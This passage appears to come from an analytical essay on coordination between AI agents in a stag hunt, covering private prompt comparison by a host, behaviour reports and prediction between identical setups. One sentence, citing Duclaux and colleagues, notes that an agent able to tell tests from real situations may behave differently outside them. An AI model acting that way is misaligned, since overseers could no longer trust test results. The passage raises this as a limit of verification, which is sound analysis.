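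In the stag hunt, the agents are back to two equilibria, and in one of them both hunt stag. An owner who expects the partner to hunt stag gains nothing by secretly telling its agent to hunt hare, so even a partial check can be reassuring. But the check cannot rule out that an owner has told its agent to be cautious, as the insurer did. Test results leave a similar gap because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, an agent that can tell a test from the real situation can behave differently outside the tests.

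Owners may not want to reveal their agents' prompts to each other. A company that hosts both agents could compare the prompts privately and report whether they match, but learning that they differ would not be very informative because many differences are harmless. The host could instead run each agent's complete setup in the stag hunt and report how often each agent hunts stag. Both agents would need to receive the report and know that the other had received it.

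Two agents whose code or weights match perfectly can each use the past behaviour of the same setup to predict the other's choice, although the match alone does not show that they will hunt stag. If that setup has usually hunted stag in earlier games like this one, a causal reasoner can use the record as readily as an evidential reasoner can.
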